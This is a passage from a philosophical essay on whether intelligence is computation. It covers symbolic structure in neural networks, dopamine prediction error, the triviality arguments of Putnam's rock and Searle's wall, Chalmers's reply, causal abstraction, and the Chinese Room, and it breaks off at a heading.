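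Larger networks and more data account for only part of the improvement. Griffiths and colleagues also credit meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems instead of one large one. Each problem gives a few examples of a new rule to apply to new cases, so the network gets better at generalising from examples. Networks trained this way can match how people combine newly learned rules, including some of the errors people make. A purely symbolic model has trouble accounting for such errors. People struggle with grammatical sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", and, like language models, they tend to judge an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

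The networks still differ from people in important ways. Changes in capitalisation or spelling can affect whether a language model gives an unsafe answer, and image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. Language models also train on trillions of words, whereas a person learns language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million. The training data come from systems with symbolic structure, such as natural language, mathematics and computer code. Griffiths and colleagues therefore still use symbols at the highest of Marr's three levels, to describe the problem that both people and networks have to solve, but they doubt that either solves it using symbols.

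That doubt may go too far. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network has found an alternative to symbols or has learned to build something like them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked inside the networks to find out. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they start from the problem of word order. A network represents words as lists of numbers, called vectors. If "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), adding them gives (1, 1) regardless of which animals are doing the chasing.

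One solution, which Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s, is to give each grammatical role a vector as well, and to multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. If "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), each sentence becomes a grid of four numbers. The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out:

| | Cats chase dogs: subject | Cats chase dogs: object | Dogs chase cats: subject | Dogs chase cats: object |
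|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dogs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The grids differ, so the network can represent who is chasing whom. In a real network the vectors would have hundreds or thousands of numbers and would look like noise, but they could still have this structure.

McCoy and colleagues tested for it by fitting a formula of this kind to a network's internal vectors, replacing the vectors with the formula's output, and checking whether the network still gave the right answers. For ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the best version of the formula worked at least 99.98 percent of the time. They then tried GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, code and three kinds of grammatical transformation. When the formula replaced the model's representations of the input, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every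 task.

The researchers also edited the representations. When the model was working on −2 + 3 × −4, for example, they could subtract the part that encoded the 3 in its position and add the part for an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model's answer changed as predicted about 90 percent of the time. This is much better evidence than good answers alone, because it shows that the model relies on the structure the researchers found, which could otherwise have been just a convenient way to describe the model.

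The match is imperfect, however, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them. The tasks they tested were fairly simple and structured, and they had to guess in advance which roles the network might use. Other researchers have found that a network trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" is always the subject often makes mistakes when the hedgehog is the object, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected. So their dilemma was partly right. Networks seem to handle language and logic by developing something close to symbols, but they can develop it through training, without anyone writing the rules. This gives some support to Newell and Simon's claim that symbols are necessary, but only if approximate symbols count.

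### Dopamine and the success of computational models

Another argument for computation is that computational models explain how brains work. Colombo and Piccinini use the example of learning from rewards. A honeybee has to decide which flowers to visit, and it does better if it learns which colours go with the most nectar. A simple rule for doing this is:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

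new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose a bee expects 4 units of nectar from a blue flower and gets 10. The error is +6, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the bee adds half of that to its expectation, which becomes 7. If the next blue flower also yields 10, the error is +3 and the expectation rises to 8.5. If the third is empty, the error is −8.5 and the expectation falls to 4.25. When the bee gets exactly what it expects, the error is zero and its expectation stays the same.

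In the 1990s, researchers found this pattern in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The neurons fired in a burst when an animal received more reward than expected, did not change their activity when the reward was as expected, and paused when it fell short. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these neurons signal the prediction error. The pause especially supports this idea, because a neuron that simply responded to reward would also fire for an expected one, and there would be no reason for it to go quieter when a reward failed to arrive.

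According to the dopamine hypothesis, the brain itself performs the calculation. This is a stronger claim than a climate scientist makes by modeling a storm on a computer, since the scientist need not think that the storm calculates anything. The hypothesis also connects three levels that researchers often study separately: the animal's problem of getting more reward, a rule for solving it, and particular cells. This is good evidence for the weak reading and against Epstein, who rejects that reading.

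The dopamine finding gives much weaker support to the strong reading. Dopamine has other functions in the nervous system, and one circuit that computes an error does not show that everything relevant to intelligence is computation. The rule itself fits into two lines of code that no one would call intelligent.

The same kind of learning has helped AI systems to play Go at a superhuman level, and Colombo and Piccinini count the success of AI as further support for the computational theory. If minds are computing systems, it should be possible to reproduce their abilities in machines, and researchers keep doing so. This evidence bears more directly on what computation can achieve than on how minds work, because a machine might do what people do by quite different means, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Colombo and Piccinini don't support the path claim, saying that we don't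 understand general intelligence well enough to be confident about whether or when machines will have it.

### Agüera y Arcas on life, prediction and intelligence

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who leads research on AI and artificial life, makes a much more sweeping case in *What is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that prediction and intelligence are equivalent, and that large language models are really intelligent. The Los Angeles Review of Books sums up his thesis as the claim that intelligence needs only the "right" code, because it is made of computation. This is the strong reading of the view that intelligence is computation, and it applies to neural networks as much as to programs that people write by hand.

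Agüera y Arcas begins with life. In the late 1940s, von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. He concluded that it would need a tape of instructions, a constructor that builds whatever the tape describes, and a way of copying the tape for the next machine. Biologists later found that cells have something similar, with DNA as the tape and ribosomes, which assemble proteins, as the constructors. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas (2025) calls the constructor a universal Turing machine that works on atoms and molecules, and infers that "life itself is inherently computational".

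He also cites experiments in which self-copying programs appear without a designer. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues let short random programs run together and modify one another. The researchers set no goal and did not reward copying, yet self-replicating programs tended to arise, and more complex dynamics followed. In one version, which used a language with only eight basic instructions, replicators appeared after a few million interactions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025).

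Agüera y Arcas connects life to intelligence by arguing that replicators in a changing world would benefit from anticipating what happens next. He told April Cashin-Garbutt, in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (2025), that he was not sure life and intelligence are different. His main evidence from AI is LaMDA, an early large language model from Google. He spent many nights in 2021 talking with it and found that it could hold an interesting conversation and do a wide range of language tasks, which nobody had expected from next-word prediction.

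The experiments show that order can arise without a designer, but they do not show that life is computational. The random programs ran on a computer, so everything they did was computation. The dispute is over whether the chemistry of early Earth was computation in the same sense.

Agüera y Arcas's argument about function has a similar gap. He imagines an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes and points out that a patient would not care what it was made of, as long as it worked. This is true and supports functionalism, as Putnam's octopus does. He adds that the functions of living things are also computable functions in Turing's sense, but a computer cannot filter blood or digest food by calculating. The strong reading therefore needs the further claim that intelligence, unlike these functions, can be achieved by calculating alone.

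Prediction can require intelligence. To predict the next word after "17 plus 25 equals", a model has to add, unless it has memorised the answer, and to predict the next line of a proof, it may have to understand the proof. But a machine can predict the tides years ahead without being intelligent, so predicting well is not enough. Language models have to predict a much wider variety of things, because people have written about almost everything they think about. Prediction explains how one simple training goal could produce many abilities. It is less convincing as a definition of intelligence, particularly since next-word prediction is now only part of how developers train these models.

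## Whether computation is in the object or in the eye of the observer

If intelligence consists in the right computation, there must be a fact about which computations a brain or a machine carries out. But a program consists of abstract states and rules, while a brain or a chip has only physical states, such as voltages and chemical concentrations. Philosophers use the term "implementation" for the relation between a program and the physical system that runs it. Some argue that this relation is so easy to satisfy that a rock or a wall implements every program. If they are right, the view that intelligence consists in the right computation implies that rocks are intelligent, and computation cannot explain what is special about brains.

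### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

These "triviality arguments" rely on the simple mapping account of implementation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out. On this account, an object implements a program if someone can pair its physical states with the program's states so that, whenever the program's rule leads from one state to another, the object goes from a physical state paired with the first to one paired with the second. Engineers similarly pair a chip's voltages with 1s and 0s to show that it adds. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, finds the account attractive because it adds no substantial assumptions to the mathematical theory of computation.

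Putnam's 1988 case against the computational theory he had once defended is a proof based on this account. Take a very simple automaton, which has two states, A and B, and keeps switching between them. A rock implements it over four minutes as follows:

1. Write down what the automaton does, with one state per minute: A, B, A, B.
2. Record the rock's complete physical condition, down to the last molecule, during each minute, and call the four conditions r1, r2, r3 and r4. Putnam assumed that no two of these are the same, because light, heat and gravity from outside keep changing the rock.
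3. Define a physical state that the rock is in whenever it is in r1 or r3, and pair it with A. Define another that covers r2 and r4, and pair it with B.
4. Check the transitions. The rock goes from "r1 or r3" to "r2 or r4", back again, and then to "r2 or r4" once more, just as the automaton goes from A to B to A to B.

The simple mapping account allows a state like "r1 or r3", even though physicists would have no use for it. The same method works for longer runs and for automata with millions of states. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton that takes no input.

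Minds and computers take input, and a rock does not give sensible replies to questions. For systems with inputs and outputs, Putnam drew a weaker conclusion, that anything with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. He wrote that functionalism "would imply behaviourism". If Putnam is right, Block's lookup table implements the same inner program as a machine that works the answers out, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the table is unintelligent because of how it produces its answers.

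John Searle made a similar claim in 1990 about the wall behind him. He suggested that its molecules move in so many ways that some pattern among them has the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program. Searle gave no proof, but Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996 and noted that it resembled an objection the mathematician Max Newman had made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman argued that if any relation is allowed, claiming that a collection of things has a certain structure amounts to little more than claiming that there are enough of them.

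J. Mark Bishop applies Putnam's method to consciousness in an argument called "Dancing with Pixies", which Bishop and Nasuto restate in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026). Suppose running a certain program makes a robot feel pain, and someone records all the robot's inputs over a few minutes. Given those inputs, the program can only go through one sequence of states. A rock can go through the same sequence under Putnam's pairing. If running the program is enough for pain, the rock is in pain too, and so are clouds and rivers. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that running a program is not enough for consciousness.

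### Accepting that the rock computes

Schweizer points out that none of this is a problem unless we assume that implementing the right program is sufficient for having a mind. He rejects that assumption and grants that a bucket of water can implement any program. The bucket doesn't use language, plan or learn, so it has no mental abilities for a computational theory to explain. People do these things, and the programs their brains implement may help to explain how. He also observes that nobody thinks the simple mapping account threatens electrical engineering.

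This reply gives up the strong reading to save the weak one. It also does not affect the possibility claim if intelligence means performance, because the rock performs nothing. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a related objection from computational complexity, the study of how much work a computation takes. To pair a rock's states with those of a chess program, someone must already know which states the program will go through, and they find that out by running the program on something else. All the computation needed to play chess goes into making the pairing, so nobody could use the rock to choose a move.

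### Chalmers on what the object would have done

Defenders of the strong reading need a stricter account of implementation, and Chalmers (1996) offers one in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He points out that a program also has rules for situations that don't arise. WordStar has a rule for every key, including the ones a particular user never presses. Putnam's pairing covers only the four conditions the rock was actually in. If someone had kicked the rock during the second minute, it would have been in some other condition, which the pairing doesn't connect with any state of the automaton.

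Chalmers noticed that requiring the right transitions even for states that never occur is still not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which ticks reliably whatever else happens, and a dial that stays where someone sets it. Suppose the automaton also has two more states, C and D, which alternate with each other and which it never reaches from A. We can pair odd and even ticks with A and B when the dial is at 1, and with C and D when it is at 2. The rock then has the right transitions even for the unused states, because it would have gone through C, D, C, D if someone had set the dial to 2.

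Chalmers therefore adds a requirement about the object's parts. Each state of Putnam's automaton is a single label, but the state of a real program consists of the values of many variables. Chalmers represents such a state as a list of values in what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. To implement one, an object must have a separate part for each value, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rule requires.

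For example, ten switches in a ring might each be on or off, and at every step each switch copies the state its left-hand neighbour had at the step before. There are 1,024 possible combinations (2 to the power of 10), and the rule fixes which one follows each of them. If only switch 1 is on at the start, the "on" position moves around the ring and the system goes through just ten combinations. To implement the rule, an object must be such that it would also have followed the rule from any of the other 1,014. For instance, if switches 1 and 7 had both been on at the start, only switches 2 and 8 would have been on at the next step.

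To implement this rule, a rock would need ten separate regions that influence each other in exactly this way. An object whose behaviour had nothing to do with the rule would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of meeting any one of the conditions, and it would have to meet them all. Each extra switch doubles the number of conditions, so with 300 switches there would be more conditions than atoms in the observable universe. A real ring of switches meets the conditions because its wiring guarantees them.

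Bishop replied to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He imagined taking a robot that runs its full program and deleting, one at a time, the transitions it doesn't use during a particular run. The robot's physical activity during that run stays the same. By the end, only a bare sequence of states is left, which a rock could share. If the original robot was conscious during the run and the stripped one was not, deleting transitions that were never used must have made the difference.

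It is strange to believe that consciousness depends on transitions a system never uses, but natural to believe this about intelligence. A chess program stripped of every move except those it used in one game would play that game perfectly but be unable to play a different one, and nobody would call it a good player. Intelligence depends partly on what a system would do in other circumstances, so a theory of intelligence should take unused transitions into account.

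Chalmers's account still allows one object to implement several computations. For example, suppose an electronic gate with three voltage levels gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise. If only "high" counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If "medium" also counts as 1, it computes OR. Shagrir argues that a single system can implement several complex automata in this way, so if the right computation is enough for a mind, some systems might have more than one. This is awkward for the strong reading, but it is a much weaker claim than that every rock runs every program. The gate has both patterns whether or not anyone describes it.

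### Functions and mechanisms

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a mechanism is a set of organised parts that together do something, such as the chambers and valves of a heart. A mechanism computes only if medium-independent processing is one of its functions. A rock has no such function, so it does not compute, however someone labels its states. The account also explains mistakes. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 has malfunctioned because it failed to perform its function, whereas a rock has no function to fail at.

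The account can also help determine what the three-level gate computes, because other parts of the machine respond to the gate's output. If those parts respond the same way to low and medium voltages but differently to high ones, then only "high" works as a 1 in that machine, and the gate functions there as an AND gate.

It is less clear where functions come from. For organs, one answer is that their functions are the ones that helped ancestors survive. For computers, the obvious answer is that the people who build and use them give them their functions, which seems to make computation depend on an observer again. But what engineers built a chip to do is a fact, whereas an onlooker who decides to treat a wall as running WordStar could just as well have chosen a different program.

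Some people welcome the conclusion that everything computes, such as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who has written that the universe is "constantly computing its future state from its current state". Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, replies that anyone who holds that everything is a computer has to explain what it would take for something not to be one. If a physical process were nothing more than the computation it performs, anything that performed the same computation would be the same process, so a simulated hurricane would be a hurricane. If the claim is only that everything can be described as a computer, Müller thinks it is useful only as a metaphor, because any process has many such descriptions and nothing in the process singles one out. The claim that everything computes would not help the argument for general AI either, because bouncing balls would compute just as brains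 do.

### Swapping a network's inner states

Researchers can now test whether an artificial neural network implements a particular algorithm, because they can read and change every number inside the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define implementation as a relation they call causal abstraction. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's inner states has effects that match those of changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm.

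Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects, each either matching or mismatched, and has to judge whether the same relation holds within both pairs. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, since both pairs match, and also for two mismatched pairs. It is "no" if only one pair matches. The natural algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, compares those in the second, and then compares the two results.

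Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that does this with each object coded as 0 or 1. For the first pair, one unit subtracts the second number from the first and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 if not. Another unit does the same with the subtraction reversed. Both units output 0 if the objects match, and one outputs 1 if they don't. Two more units do the same for the second pair, and later units compare the results.

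To check whether the first two units really carry the result of the first comparison, a researcher can swap their values between runs:

| | Inputs | First two units | Answer the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes |
| Second run | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| First run again, with the units' values from the second run | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | no |

In the last run, the network still receives two matching pairs. If it answers "no", the units play the role of the algorithm's first comparison. Researchers repeat this test, called an interchange intervention, with many combinations of inputs.

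Correct answers alone would not show this. With this coding, the right answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a network could get every question right by checking whether the sum of its four inputs is even. It would not compare any two objects, and none of its units would carry the result of the first comparison.

Networks that learn the task from examples are messier than this hand-built one. Geiger and his co-workers looked for the algorithm's variables in a trained network and could not find them in any set of individual neurons. The network had spread each variable over many neurons, and they found the variables by rotating the space of the neurons' activity, which means looking at weighted sums of many neurons instead of at each neuron separately.

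If any amount of transformation is acceptable, Putnam's problem returns. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that with no limit on the transformations, any network that solves a task and meets a few other conditions implements any algorithm for it. The network that adds up its inputs would then also count as comparing pairs. The transformations needed are so convoluted that the researchers struggled to find them in practice, even with multi-layered neural networks.

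Geiger and colleagues would keep a liberal definition of implementation and accept that many true claims about implementation explain very little. They think a good explanation should also predict what a system will do with new material. If a child solves the task by comparing pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. Work by Huang and colleagues suggests this standard is useful for language models. Variables found with simple, linear transformations helped predict how the models would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

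This seems a good answer for the weak reading, because researchers choose which behaviour to explain but can't choose whether the prediction comes true. It is less satisfying for the strong reading, because Geiger and colleagues also think that how good an explanation is depends partly on people's goals and background knowledge. If several algorithms predict a system's behaviour equally well, their account does not settle which algorithm makes the system intelligent.

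### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that all such accounts rest on a mistake, because computation is a description of physical processes and never happens in them by itself. In his view, the description needs a "mapmaker", a conscious being who sorts continuous physical states into a finite set of symbols.

He distinguishes discretization from alphabetization, though people often conflate them. Discretization is a transistor settling at a stable 5 volts, which it can do without anyone's help. Alphabetization is treating that voltage as the symbol "1", which only a mapmaker can do. Only a mapmaker can ignore the difference between 2.0 and 2.1 volts, which is physically real but doesn't affect the program. He concludes that if computation needs a conscious mapmaker, it can't be what produces consciousness.

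Lerchner argues against Piccinini with a "melody paradox", in which a device steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key someone uses to interpret them, the voltages could be a melody, the same melody backward, a stream of stock prices or, if grouped differently, noise.

The melodies and the stock prices are not much of a problem for Piccinini, because they differ only in what the voltages stand for, which his definition of computation does not mention. The "noise" case is harder, since it changes which voltages count as the same symbol. But the device's own parts also group voltages. A transistor that switches at 1 volt responds in nearly the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts. Engineers designed it to do that, but it does so whether or not anyone is there. Lerchner accepts that stable physical states exist without observers, so he leaves the mapmaker mostly the job of naming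 them, and it's hard to see why a machine's abilities should depend on the names.

### Bishop and Nasuto against the mechanistic account

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner's conclusion and try to close this gap. They start with a gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true". They conclude that what a device computes always depends partly on an observer's choice, although they grant that a more complex system allows fewer consistent interpretations.

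This example is weaker than the three-level gate because swapping "true" and "false" everywhere in a machine keeps all the relations between its parts the same. Someone who thinks, as Chalmers does, that intelligence depends on the pattern of causes can treat the two labellings as different descriptions of one pattern.

Bishop and Nasuto also doubt that natural selection can single out one computational description of the brain, as the mechanistic account needs. Evolution favours a mechanism because it does something useful, and many computational descriptions may fit that mechanism equally well. Scientists can require each part of a computational model to correspond to a part of the brain, but in Bishop and Nasuto's view this only makes the model a more accurate description. They have a point if a theory needs exactly one correct description. The strong reading may not need that, since a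 brain could implement several computations and be intelligent because of one of them.

Bishop and Nasuto's most general argument is a reply to Ryota Kanai, who defends a version of computationalism based on a system's own causal organisation. Kanai's slogan is "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They agree that voltages affect one another whether or not anyone is watching, but object that "the right organisation" refers to a type of system, that types are abstract, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to the type.

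This objection would apply equally to "storm" and "heart", which are also types that people had to define, but storms don't depend on observers. It would also apply to Bishop and Nasuto's own theory that consciousness requires a self-maintaining metabolism, since that is a type too. They answer that they identify each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, and do not claim that consciousness in general is one type of process. But applying their theory to a new machine requires a general standard for which processes count. If facts about the world can settle whether something has a metabolism, they can also settle whether it has a certain causal organisation.

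*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) puts the burden on critics to name the structure that computers lack and explain why consciousness needs it. It does not claim to have shown that consciousness is computational, or that ordinary digital computers have the right organisation for a mind like ours. That seems a fair summary of the dispute, because the triviality arguments defeat the simple mapping account as a basis for the strong reading but don't show that every stricter account fails.

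### What follows for intelligence

If nothing computes except under somebody's description, as Lerchner and Bishop and Nasuto argue, then Premise 1 is false on the strong reading, because intelligence would have to be something physical rather than a computation. But this would not change what any machine can do. Bishop points out that a chess program could also control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, so what the program is "doing" depends on how people use it. The program would still win at chess when people connected it to a chessboard.

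If AGI is a matter of performance, supporters of the possibility claim can therefore keep it with a small change of wording. They can claim that a physical device of the kind engineers call a computer could do what a generally intelligent person does, rather than that a computation could be generally intelligent. Lerchner does not dispute this. He expects highly capable AGI and describes it as a "powerful, but inherently non-sentient tool".

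Bishop and Nasuto disagree with him here. They accept that language models can reason, translate and write, often as well as competent people. But they argue that computation alone cannot achieve AGI, which they define as "the full replication of human intelligence across all domains of human life". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human consciousness may have physical effects of its own, and so help to cause what people do.
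2. Computation is only a description, so it has no causal power and cannot do the work that consciousness does.
3. So a system that only computes cannot reproduce everything a conscious person can do.

Bishop and Nasuto present the first step as tentative. They cite several theories of how consciousness might act on the brain, including one by Karl Popper and John Eccles in which the mind influences whether nerve cells release their chemical signals. They say these theories together suggest that such an effect is "at least possible", and they leave open whether any of them is correct. Because the first step is only a possibility, the argument can show only that its conclusion may be true, but they conclude that AGI "cannot be realised by computation alone".

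The second step has a different problem. If computation is only a description, then no real machine "only computes". A computer is a physical object with electric currents, and it has whatever causal powers those give it. Bishop and Nasuto can't conclude that the machine lacks causal powers just because an abstract description lacks them.

Even if both steps were sound, the conclusion about performance would not follow. Consciousness might help cause a person's chess moves, but a machine can find equally good moves by other means. They would need to show that consciousness contributes something to human performance that no other physical process in a computer could supply. They also appeal to a mathematical argument by the biologist Robert Rosen that living systems are not mechanisms. If it succeeds, it shows that no computer is alive, but not that there is a task only a living thing can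 perform.

Bishop and Nasuto's definition of AGI makes their conclusion easier to accept. A machine may well be unable to replicate a human life in full, including hunger and the fear of death. But most people who predict AGI mean something less demanding, such as a system that can do the intellectual work people do. Bishop and Nasuto give no example of such work that requires consciousness and so is beyond a computer.

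## Whether a program can understand

Even if computation is a real feature of machines, a computer running exactly the right program might not understand anything. The best-known argument for this is the Chinese Room, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he did not. Some researchers believed that such a program literally understood the story.

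Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He follows the rules to identify characters by their shapes alone and to choose which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. He does not know that the incoming characters are a story and questions about it, or that the ones he hands out are the answers. His answers look just like a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so the program cannot be what gives it understanding.

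The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a more formal version that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Form is not the same as content, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

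This is an argument against the strong reading, at least if intelligence includes understanding, but it does not imply that machines can't think. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) calls the brain a machine and leaves open whether silicon chips could think. He argues that a thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, just as an electric engine needs a certain power to drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does. He thinks running a program does not supply those powers.

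### Whether a running program is only form

Few critics deny that thoughts are about things. Chalmers instead attacks the step from claims about programs to a conclusion about running them. He parodies it by arguing that because recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. A recipe isn't crumbly, but baking is a physical process that can make something crumbly. Running a program is also a physical process, so it could have properties that the program itself lacks.

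The parody is not quite fair, since a recipe requires particular materials, such as flour, and a program does not. Searle can therefore reply that two machines running the same program need share only their form. But they also share a pattern of causes, in which one state brings about the next. If his opponents mean that pattern, he has to show that no pattern of causes is enough for content, and this is much less obvious than the claim that marks on paper have no meaning of their own.

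The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare the room to someone waving a magnet in the dark. Waving the magnet produces electromagnetic waves but no visible light, yet light is electromagnetic. Shuffling symbols by hand may likewise be too slow and small for anyone to recognise as understanding. Searle answers that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas 0s and 1s have no power except to cause the next step of the program. That is true of the abstract symbols, but the voltages in a computer do have physical effects. Searle replies that his opponents can't appeal to the voltages, because they think the hardware is irrelevant. But they can hold that the pattern of causes matters even if the material doesn't.

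### Who might understand Chinese

The most common objection, called the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room. He does the job of a computer's processor, and the whole system, including the rule book, notes and stores of symbols, might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers by imagining that he memorises everything and does all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

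But things can happen inside a person without their knowledge. Jack Copeland points out that parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even in people who couldn't solve them on paper. David Cole adds that the answers in Chinese would not be Searle's. If someone asked how tall he was or what he had for breakfast, the reply would reflect the history and tastes in the program, so if anyone understands the conversation, it is a second person who shares Searle's head.

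Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second person is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. The objection is fair, since Copeland and Cole have not shown that anyone understands Chinese. But they don't need to, because Searle argues that nobody understands Chinese on the grounds that he himself doesn't, and this follows only if there could be no one else who does.

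The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, attacks the memorising step with a simpler room, where the task is to add twenty ten-digit numbers. There are 10 to the power of 200 possible questions, so no rule book could list the answers. Any book that fits in the room must contain a method of addition, and someone who memorises the method and uses it correctly can add. This seems right about the skill but is less convincing about meaning, because a person who didn't recognise the digits could follow the method perfectly without realising that they stood for quantities.

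### Robots and simulated brains

According to the robot reply, a program shut in a room understands nothing, but the same program in a robot might. With cameras and arms, the robot could see and cook hamburgers, and so connect the word "hamburger" with the food. Searle answers that the camera would only supply more symbols. If he sat inside the robot, he would look up strings of digits and send out others, without knowing that the first came from a camera and the second moved an arm.

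He also points out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. This is a problem for the strong reading, because the right computation would also need the right connections to the world. It does not rule out a machine that understands, because cameras can connect computers to the world. Many philosophers think that thoughts get their content from causal connections with what they are about. Fodor accepted that a little man reading symbols inside a robot is the wrong kind of connection, but noted that there could still be a right kind. He admitted that nobody knew what it was.

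A different proposal is to simulate every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. In reply, Searle imagines replacing the computer with water pipes whose connections correspond to those between neurons. He follows the rule book to open the right valves, and the answers come out at the far end. He thinks it is obvious that he and the pipes don't understand Chinese, either separately or together. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

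It is less obvious that the system doesn't understand Chinese if it has as many parts as a brain, since no single neuron understands Chinese either. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to signals in the same way. The person would go on talking normally but, if Searle is right, would eventually stop meaning anything by the words. Nothing the person did or said would reveal when this happened. Searle calls it an empirical question which materials can support understanding, but if behaviour cannot settle it, he needs to explain what evidence could.

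The argument also applies to neural networks. In his 1990 article, Searle describes a gym full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit in a network, and points out that one person could do the same calculations in sequence. Searle could also produce a large language model's replies by doing its arithmetic by hand, given enough paper and an enormous amount of time.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

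Searle also accuses his opponents of confusing a simulation with the real thing. Nobody expects a fire simulated on a computer to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone, so he asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

Whether simulating something reproduces it depends on what is simulated. A storm consists of wind and water, and a program that models one contains neither. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 does add them, and gets 42. Chalmers explains the difference by saying that some properties depend only on how a system's parts are organised, so any system organised the same way has them too. Adding is apparently one of these properties, and being wet is not.

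Searle argues that computers do not understand even arithmetic. A computer that prints 4 in response to 2 + 2 has, he says, no idea that 4 means 4. But he also writes that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality" (intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something). He therefore accepts that the machine finds the answers, and denies only that it knows what they are about. People use "arithmetic" to mean both finding the answers and knowing what they are about, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

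"Intelligence" has the same ambiguity. If only performance counts, a simulation of intelligence can be real intelligence, just as the simulated chess player's moves are real moves. If intelligence includes knowing what the answers are about, neither the calculator example nor the storm example settles whether a simulation could have that knowledge.

### Intelligence without consciousness

Intelligence, in the sense that matters for most forecasts of AGI, is the ability to solve problems and reach goals in many different circumstances. Understanding is grasping what words or situations mean, and consciousness is having experiences. Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, but by 2010 he was describing it as proof that programs are not enough for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this shift. Searle links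 understanding to consciousness because he thinks a mental state can be about something only if it is at least potentially conscious. Someone who rejects that link could think that a program might understand Chinese without experiencing anything, or that a robot might have a dog's experiences without understanding any language.

A system might be intelligent without being conscious, since the definition of intelligence does not include experience. People do some clever things unconsciously, such as the calculations involved in catching a ball. Searle's room does something much harder, conversing as well as a native speaker, though on his account nothing in it consciously understands the conversation. If such a room is possible, excellent conversation does not require consciousness of what is said.

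No one has shown that a real machine could do everything people do without being conscious, and so far the only generally intelligent systems are people. The Chinese Room can't settle whether consciousness is necessary, because Searle assumes that the room performs perfectly.

This assumption also raises a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection depends on what animals do, so if a creature without understanding could behave just as well, it is unclear why understanding evolved. Searle could answer that brains made of cells use understanding to produce intelligent behaviour, as animals use hearts to pump blood. That answer is reasonable, but it allows for other ways of producing the same behaviour, just as there are other kinds of pump.

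### Learning meaning from words alone

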